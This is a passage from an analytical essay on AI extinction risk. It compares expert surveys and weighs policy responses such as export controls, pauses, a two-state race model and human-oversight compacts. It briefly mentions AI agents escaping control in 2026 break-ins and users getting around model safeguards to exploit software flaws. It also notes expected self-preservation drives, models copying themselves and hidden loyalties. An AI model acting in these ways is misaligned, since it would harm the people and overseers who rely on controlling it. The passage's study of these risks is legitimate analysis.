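Rough arithmetic shows how much selection matters. Suppose an outsider gives a 5 per cent chance that AI is as dangerous as insiders claim, and thinks insiders would be twice as likely to issue such warnings if the danger were real. Hearing the warnings should raise the outsider's estimate to about 9.5 per cent. If insiders would have said the same thing either way, the estimate should stay at 5 per cent. The 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* shouldn't count as 1,171 independent warnings, because the signatories read the same papers and talk to each other.

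Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale, and many people took it for marketing, since saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Others think the companies want regulation that only the largest of them could afford to follow. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* had suspected the opposite, that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by weakening the case for regulation. Either could be true of some executives. But because critics have used the same warnings to support opposite theories, commercial motives probably explain less than they suppose.

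The marketing theory also fits some of the facts poorly. The warnings drew calls for a boycott and helped the case for bills that would halt the companies' main work. Anthropic's plan to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is weak evidence either way, because companies disclose every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. And a commercial motive can't explain the warnings from Russell, a university professor, or Hinton, who gave up his job at Google.

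Axios, which published several of these warnings, called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but still thought it reckless to ignore them. That assessment is about right. The warnings give good reason for someone independent to inspect the unreleased models, though they are a poor substitute for doing so.

### Does the concern distract from present harms?

In the same editorial, *Nature*'s editors also urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price, who wrote his article largely in reply, asks why society shouldn't care about both present and future risks, and adds that the same regulators will have to deal with them. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said much the same when he released the 2023 sentence.

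This answer works better for concern than for money or time. A researcher who spends a year studying deceptive models can't spend that year checking hiring software for bias. Brookings made this argument and recommended that researchers and policymakers devote most of their time to more urgent harms while resources are scarce. (It disclosed that Meta is one of its donors.) The argument is sound if superintelligence is remote. Brookings thought it was, largely because of the claim about AI research that is now out of date. But it still accepted that developers would have to solve misalignment before building such a system.

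*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs a subtler version of the objection. In this version, AI can threaten humanity's existence only with the help of human frailty, and people already have other reasons to reduce that frailty, so they needn't devote many resources to takeover scenarios specifically. That conclusion is the weak step, and the paper calls it open to debate. A more careful company would still need to know how to tell an honest model from a deceptive one, and general improvements in human conduct won't provide that knowledge.

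Better containment and faster reporting would help with both present and future dangers, because the break-ins of 2026 harmed companies and are also the best evidence so far about how agents escape control.

Lichtenberg's explanation of why Coxon's post spread so far is also in tension with the objection. By September, many Americans were already angry about data centres and electricity bills, and he thinks this made them more willing to listen to a warning about extinction. If he is right, anger about a present problem drew attention to a future danger. His explanation doesn't establish whether legislators then spent less time on the electricity bills.

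## What surveys of experts show, and what they cannot

Public warnings come from people who decided to speak up, while a survey can put the same question to many researchers, including those who have never signed a letter. But surveys about AI catastrophe ask different questions of different groups, so results that seem to conflict can both be accurate. In one survey, 3 per cent of researchers named extinction as their greatest worry about AI. In another, about half thought AI had at least a one-in-ten chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad.

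### Six surveys compared

The usual baseline is the October 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

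A team at University College London surveyed AI researchers without asking for probabilities. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers to say in their own words what one thing worried them most, and analysed 4,260 survey responses. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts whether they agreed with nine statements about AI, looking for the beliefs behind their disagreement.

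*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 kinds of risk over five years. It uses a Delphi study, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part.

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for AI safety leaders surveyed its attendees, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The most recent of the six surveys is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the ninth survey of a standing panel. It covers AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

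| Survey | Date | Who answered | What they estimated or said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 published AI researchers | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | Their greatest worry about AI | Malicious use 10.6%, existential risk 3.4% |
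| Field | Published January 2025 | 111 AI experts | Agreement with nine statements | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, 43% say people overstate the risk |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 experts on AI risk | Chance within five years of over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Weapons and cyberattacks 21%, misalignment about 17% |
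| Summit of AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 attendees | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Chance by 2100 that AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

### Who is asked, and who answers

The summit attendees and the researchers in the 2023 survey considered almost the same event. The median attendee thought it five times as likely as the median researcher did, even though the attendees' question covered only the years before 2100 and the researchers' had no deadline. Two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from differences in who took part. Few people would attend a meeting about threats to humanity's survival unless they already took such threats seriously.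 One critic added that the organisers had chosen invitees partly because those people agreed with a particular set of ideas.

Field's small sample shows a similar divide. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27 on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. But only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from one fellowship.

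Even a survey sent to a well-chosen group can give a misleading result if worried people are more likely to reply. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a survey and 200 of them worry about extinction. If 20 per cent of the worried researchers reply and 7.5 per cent of the others do, 40 of the 100 replies will come from worried researchers. The share of researchers who worry would then appear to be 40 per cent, twice the true share.

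The overall response rate in that example is 10 per cent, the same as Field's. O'Donovan's team reported 7.6 per cent. Such low rates could bias the results in either direction, because a researcher who is tired of hearing about doom may be just as keen to reply as one who fears it. Grace and colleagues checked for this problem and found similar response rates across most of the groups they compared. That is reassuring, but the check can't reveal the opinions of people who didn't reply.

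A newer survey suggests that researchers have become more cautious. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35 per cent of Grace's respondents wanted slower progress and 39 per cent wanted faster progress.

Opinion may well have moved after the incidents of 2026, but these two figures can't show by how much unless similar people answered similar questions. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally, which would include their own. It is easier to favour slowing down a few large companies than to favour slowing down your own work as well.

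### One sample, two averages

The general extinction question in the 2023 survey had a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Ten invented answers show how this can happen:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 70

The median, the middle of the list, is 5 per cent. The mean is the total, 164, divided by ten, or 16.4 per cent. The two most worried people contribute 120 of the 164 points. If the person who answered 70 had answered 10 instead, the mean would be 10.4 per cent and the median would still be 5 per cent.

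On a related question, about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as extinction, the mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 per cent between 2022 and 2023, while the median stayed at 5. A journalist could truthfully report either that researchers had become less worried on average or that the typical researcher's estimate hadn't changed.

The median can also change a lot when opinion differs only slightly, because people tend to answer in round numbers. On the general extinction question, 47 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, so the median fell below 10 per cent, at 5. A separate group answered a question about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. In that group, the share giving at least 10 per cent was four percentage points higher, at 51 per cent, and the median was twice as high, at 10.

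That result is also odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The difference may be partly chance, since different people answered the two questions. Describing a specific cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine, and so seem more likely.

The median and the mean both summarize researchers' opinions about the danger and do not measure the danger itself. The median better shows what a typical researcher thinks. The mean makes more sense for someone who considers every respondent equally likely to be right, because a few respondents who see a large danger should then raise the estimate.

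### Whether the question mentions extinction

Critics object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction at all. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reports the complaint that this wording promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. O'Donovan and colleagues add that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey, and that asking for predictions hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

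The second complaint is only partly fair, because the 2023 answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent and Grace and colleagues published the spread. The first is stronger, because few researchers mentioned extinction unprompted. The worries they raised most often were malicious use (10.6 per cent), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent).

Still, the London question can't replace an estimate of probability. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction may worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Respondents could name only one greatest worry, so the results don't show how many would have ranked extinction second.

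The 3.4 per cent figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They put "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) in separate categories. Adding these three to the 3.4 per cent gives 10.4 per cent, almost as many as malicious use, though this may count some people more than once because one answer could belong to up to three categories. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

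Another result from 2023 suggests that many researchers don't hold their extinction estimates very firmly. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 per cent said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yet the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something like it at 5 per cent, which would be alarming in almost any other field. Some may have entered a small round number without thinking about what it meant.

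Surveys can also ask whether experts find a risk acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the national security professionals it surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. That majority would include someone who estimates the risk at 1 per cent and would tolerate half a per cent, as well as someone who expects disaster. The answers are useful for policy, but they don't show how likely respondents think a catastrophe is.

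### Whether losing power counts

The 2023 question and the summit's question both combine extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent could give a high number while expecting everyone to survive. One summit attendee put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought this might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if people as they exist today were gone. The summit's median of 25 per cent therefore combines estimates of quite different futures.

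The Forecasting Research Institute counts only deaths, with a threshold of more than 10 per cent of the people alive, or about 820 million today. This excludes any takeover that kills few people.

The Delphi study's threshold is far lower. It defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. A hundred billion dollars is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The low threshold helps explain why the study's experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

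Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability of those risks, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent. If the same few events would cause most of the catastrophes, the chance might be little higher than the largest single figure, 21.5 per cent.

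### Weapons, dictators or rogue AI

The Delphi experts each chose their three greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent) and disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent).

This gives some support to the view that AI is most dangerous as a weapon, but only some, because the categories don't fully separate misuse from other causes of harm. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and hacking that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The experts gave the two categories the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, and nearly the same chance of catastrophe.

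The researchers surveyed in 2023 were also more concerned about people misusing AI than about rogue AI. Asked about 11 scenarios, 73 per cent said that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same share said so about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. A catastrophe from an AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. But the question didn't separate concern about how likely a scenario is from concern about how bad it would be.

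Field sorts experts into two camps. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risk. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The two camps' views resemble those of Narayanan and Kapoor and of MIRI, respectively.

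"Camps" may be too strong a word. Field's diagram links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. The average answer was also close to the middle of the scale on most of the nine statements. The experts' beliefs tend to go together in the way Field describes, but many of them probably hold some beliefs from each side.

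Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety. Of all the experts, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field concludes that people who want to explain AI safety should start with its basic concepts. That may help, but people who find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it, so their ignorance could be a result of their scepticism as well as a cause.

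The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia are now, and the other eight include the United States, Germany, Japan and India. The median expert expected little change overall, but if AI progress is rapid, saw about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of those eight would become authoritarian and a 5 per cent chance that at least three would. This isn't quite a forecast of takeover, because such a change would be a disaster for their citizens but not necessarily permanent.

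Whether a few people could use AI to seize power depends partly on how many groups can build the best systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* reports that 46 per cent expect this ability to remain limited to a few groups in 2035, while 54 per cent expect it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few chose anything in between, so an average of their answers would describe a future that hardly any of them expects.

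### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to imagine two versions of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The median expert gave these chances of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity:

| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
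|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Two people could accept every number in the table and still differ fivefold in their estimates of the risk this century, because one expects slow progress and the other rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a very large one.

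Turning the table into a single forecast requires a probability for each scenario. If the rapid scenario had a one-in-four chance and the slow one had the rest, the risk by 2100 would be 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4 per cent. (This leaves out anything in between.)

The panel's earlier work doesn't supply those probabilities. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most closely matched a rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. It first reported this as an ordinary probability, then corrected the wording after criticism in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An expert who was sure that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would give the same answer, while thinking that scenario had almost no chance of being the most popular choice.

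### Can AI experts forecast a catastrophe?

Knowing how to build AI helps a person judge what it can do and how it might fail. But a forecast of extinction also depends on how governments, armies and companies would respond, and AI researchers have no special training in that. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

Superforecasters have the opposite mix of skills. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them earned the title by predicting accurately in geopolitical contests, and research it cites shows that they stayed accurate over several years. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent.

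Experience is unlikely to show which group is right any time soon. If each group's risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate implies a 99.95 per cent chance of getting through any ten years without extinction, and the experts' estimate implies 99.6 per cent. Ten years without extinction would therefore fit both estimates almost equally well. Forecasters in geopolitical contests improve by seeing their mistakes, but nobody can learn this way from a mistake about extinction.

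Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 did poorly on some of them. They gave AI at least even odds of being able to do 33 of 39 tasks within ten years. Producing publishable mathematical theorems was one of the six they rated lower, yet AI was proving famous theorems within three years.

Their answers also changed with the wording. Researchers asked for the year in which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047 for the question about every task but 2116 for one about automating every occupation, although the two events are nearly the same.

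Other groups have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly right about scores on tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of those forecasters gave human-level AI more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. So people who worry about catastrophe can still predict AI progress well, but predicting test scores well doesn't show that their fears are accurate.

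Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction are now harder to explain by saying that they don't expect AI to improve very fast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Superforecasters also put the chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, at 70 per cent, compared with the experts' 62 per cent.

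Experts on different panels also disagree with each other. The institute's experts thought the smaller disaster, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Since they put its chance of happening by 2050 at 62 per cent, this implies roughly 15 per cent by 2031. The Delphi experts saw a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks alone, though their threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. Their definition also included damage to rights and democracy, which may explain some of the difference, but one group is probably badly wrong.

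Of the two, the Delphi panel is more likely to be too pessimistic. Some of its members volunteered, and each rated only the risks in their own specialities, which they may consider unusually important. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

### What 241 language models answered

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) gave the 2023 survey's general extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of the models' answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the human researchers.

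Agreement among language models is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 experts who had studied a problem separately, because the models learn from much of the same text, which probably includes the 2023 survey and articles about it. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18 per cent of their explanations. Developers also train models to give measured answers on controversial subjects, which may push them towards the same moderate number.

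A standard formula shows how little such agreement can be worth. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then n models provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ here, but if it were 0.5, the 241 models would be worth about two independent opinions. Even at 0.1 they would be worth fewer than ten. The same formula applies to the human researchers, though the wide spread of their answers suggests that they copy each other less.

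Kauk also asked the models to choose the most likely cause of such a disaster from four options. They chose loss of control over AI in 88 per cent of answers and almost never chose malicious use, the most common worry among researchers in the University College London survey. But Kauk's question was about an extinction-level disaster, while the researchers were naming their greatest worry of any kind.

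More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7 per cent at the lowest prices to 13.2 per cent at the highest. More capable models might assess the danger more accurately, or they might only have retained more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing this by keeping published estimates out of a model's training data and asking again.

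## What each view asks governments and companies to do

Two experts who both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent may want opposite laws, because they expect different things to go wrong. Someone who fears terrorists wants fewer people to have the strongest models, while someone who fears a coup doesn't want only a few people to have them. Between November 2025 and December 2026, governments, companies and researchers tried or proposed remedies for the dangers described by each of the five views.

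### Keeping models away from dangerous people

If AI is mainly a weapon, the obvious remedy is to control who can use it. The US government tried this on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

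A US company had reportedly warned officials that users could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. The Commerce Department relied on its powers over dual-use exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely doesn't count as an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued.

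Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that the supposed trick amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models would also do. Anthropic thought applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. But it agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

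On 26 June, the department allowed "trusted partners", including organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models four days later, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The original order had taken the models away from both defenders and attackers. The partial reopening made more sense because it gave defenders a head start.

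### Slowing down or stopping

Controlling who uses a model does little to protect against a system that acts against everyone's wishes. People who fear such a system mostly want more time, or a complete stop to its development.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and seeking wider agreement with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

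His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block training as well as release. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model from November to January.

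The wait would delay superintelligence by less than Amodei wants. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were short because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says Amodei is in effect offering to slow to 85 when he should stop the car.

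That criticism of the delay is fair, but the delay would also give evaluators time to find a fault in a model before the model could pass it on to its successor. That matters even if the delay postpones superintelligence by only a few months.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would make existing AI illegal. A ban that applies only to superintelligence may come too late, but one that also covers precursor traits may outlaw products people already use. In November, Casar called a narrower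 ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

An American ban wouldn't stop other countries. MIRI researchers estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, potentially for decades.

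The draft sets limits on the number of calculations used to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, four times the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip did 10^15 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

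Better training methods would weaken these limits. If methods became three times as efficient every year, after three years a model trained at the limit would match one that takes 27 times as many calculations today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some AI research, using interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. This ban would be harder to enforce than the training limits, because new ideas can be developed without the conspicuous electricity use of a large data centre. They accept that their proposed agreement would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, and that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

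### Would a state choose to stop?

Critics of a moratorium argue that each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a game in which two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe.

A state that wins and keeps control of its AI gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C, where C is the harm from losing control. The chance of this is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Racing improves a state's chance of beating a rival that has paused.

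Suppose the rivals are equally capable, W is 1, and technological uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1 in the model). Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent. Now suppose losing control is three times as bad as winning is good, so C is 3. The lone racer's average payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3) = 0.33

By pausing too, it would have got 0.50. The same calculation gives the other payoffs:

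| Average payoff to a state that | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses while its rival pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races while its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pauses while its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Races while its rival races | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the critics are right. Each state does better by racing, although both would be better off if both paused. When C is 3, each state does best by copying its rival, so the outcome depends on trust. When C is 10, each should pause even if the other races.

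A state prefers a joint pause to racing alone once

C ≥ W × (1 − P) × (1 − e^(−(1−s)/σ)) / (1 − s) − 1

Here P is its chance of winning when both make the same choice, and s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, 0.85. For equal rivals, the threshold is 1.59 for a joint pause and 8.86 for pausing regardless of what the rival does. If the loser would still get 30 per cent of the winner's benefits, the threshold for a joint pause falls to 0.81, so a credible promise to share the benefits of AI would make a joint pause easier to agree on.

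On these numbers, anyone who thinks extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good should want their country to pause, even if it pauses alone. But governments act on their own beliefs about the risk, and if they thought racing carried only a 5 per cent risk, the threshold for a joint pause would rise to 2.93, even though a safer race is also slower in this model.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger. Part of their evidence is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which launched the Statement on Superintelligence.

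The model's assumption most favourable to pausing is that a pause removes the danger completely and that somebody then wins safely. A pause that left much of the alignment problem unsolved would be worth less. The model also leaves out cheating and elections, and treats the contest as a single decision. It refutes the claim that self-interest always favours racing, but it doesn't establish whether governments fear losing control enough to stop.

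### Oversight and human authority

People who fear a coup want more people to be able to see and veto what the strongest AI systems do, because a ban on future superintelligence wouldn't protect citizens from a president who already had obedient AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve important uses of AI in government, roughly as the Senate confirms senior officials. Requiring this approval could replace some of the restraint that human soldiers and officials provide.

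Amodei's embedded evaluators could do something similar inside companies. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. They would have roughly the same access as employees, including to the training process, where they might find hidden loyalties as well as accidental faults. But evaluators who reported only to a chief executive or a president would offer little protection against that person.

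People who worry about a gradual handover want to keep humans in charge. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always control AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea.

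The principle doesn't specify how much control is enough. For example, an official who has to approve 200 AI recommendations a day would need help from four colleagues to spend 12 minutes on each. A country that didn't hire them could act faster, so the compact would need to set standards for oversight that people can carry out. It would also need to specify which humans are in control, because a robot army controlled by a dictator is also under human control.

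Altman and Brockman propose limiting superintelligence to address a different weakness in human oversight. They warn, according to VandeHei and Allen, that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding.

### Resilience and ordinary regulation

Kapoor and colleagues, who see AI as a tool, call resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. For example, a hospital that can restore its records from an offline backup is better protected against criminals, hostile states and runaway agents, and it doesn't need to know which of them attacked. The backup also helps against downloadable models, which their developers can't recall.

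Resilience is slow to build, however, and particular hospitals and water companies have to pay for it while everyone benefits. It is a strong remedy for most cyberattacks but a poor substitute for preventing an AI takeover, because it helps little against a disaster from which nobody could recover.

California and New York already require frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and test results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic wants a federal law that goes further by requiring risk reports at least every six months, reports of serious security incidents within 15 days, whistleblower protections and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the company. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that the plan includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so companies can't pick the most lenient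 one.

### Where the remedies conflict

Restricting access reduces misuse but lets officials decide who can use the strongest AI. The government never published its June order, so outsiders couldn't judge the threat. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had named a supply-chain risk in February. Smaller AI companies later complained that the government was keeping its rules private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Public criteria and a right of appeal would make favouritism less likely without giving everyone access.

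If a strong model is released openly for anyone to download, a president or company can't monopolise it, but its developer can't withdraw it, watch for abuse or stop people from training away its refusals. Whether open release is the right choice may depend on the harm the model could do. Defenders can repair most software within months, so openness is easier to justify for a model that helps hackers than for one that helps someone make a contagious virus.

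Safety rules could also concentrate power by driving out small companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that others can't. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million. Limiting the rules to frontier models would answer much of this objection, but it would also leave out smaller downloadable models, which have long worried safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note.

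The views are hardest to reconcile on China. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He wants to slow American companies while denying China advanced chips, remote access to data centres and stolen models. These restrictions would protect the American lead, but they could make a joint pause harder to reach.

The two-state game shows why. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and C is 3. The leader then does best by pausing and the follower by racing. The follower would join a pause only if C were at least 3.56, compared with 1.59 for equal rivals. That threshold would never exceed about 4.2, however far behind the follower fell, so a large enough fear of losing control could still bring both sides to an agreement. Chip controls therefore make it safer for the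 United States to slow down but give China little reason to do the same.

A worldwide halt would also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues would initially put the United States and China in charge of it, with inspectors monitoring most of the world's advanced chips. They admit this creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present course creates more. That judgement is plausible only if other countries and the public can check the inspectors.

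### Measures that several views support

Some measures would help whether the danger comes from AI or from the people using it.

| Measure | If AI acts against people's wishes | If people misuse AI |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model files | Makes it harder for a system to copy itself elsewhere | Keeps thieves from removing safeguards |
| Let outsiders inspect training | May reveal misalignment | May reveal a hidden loyalty |
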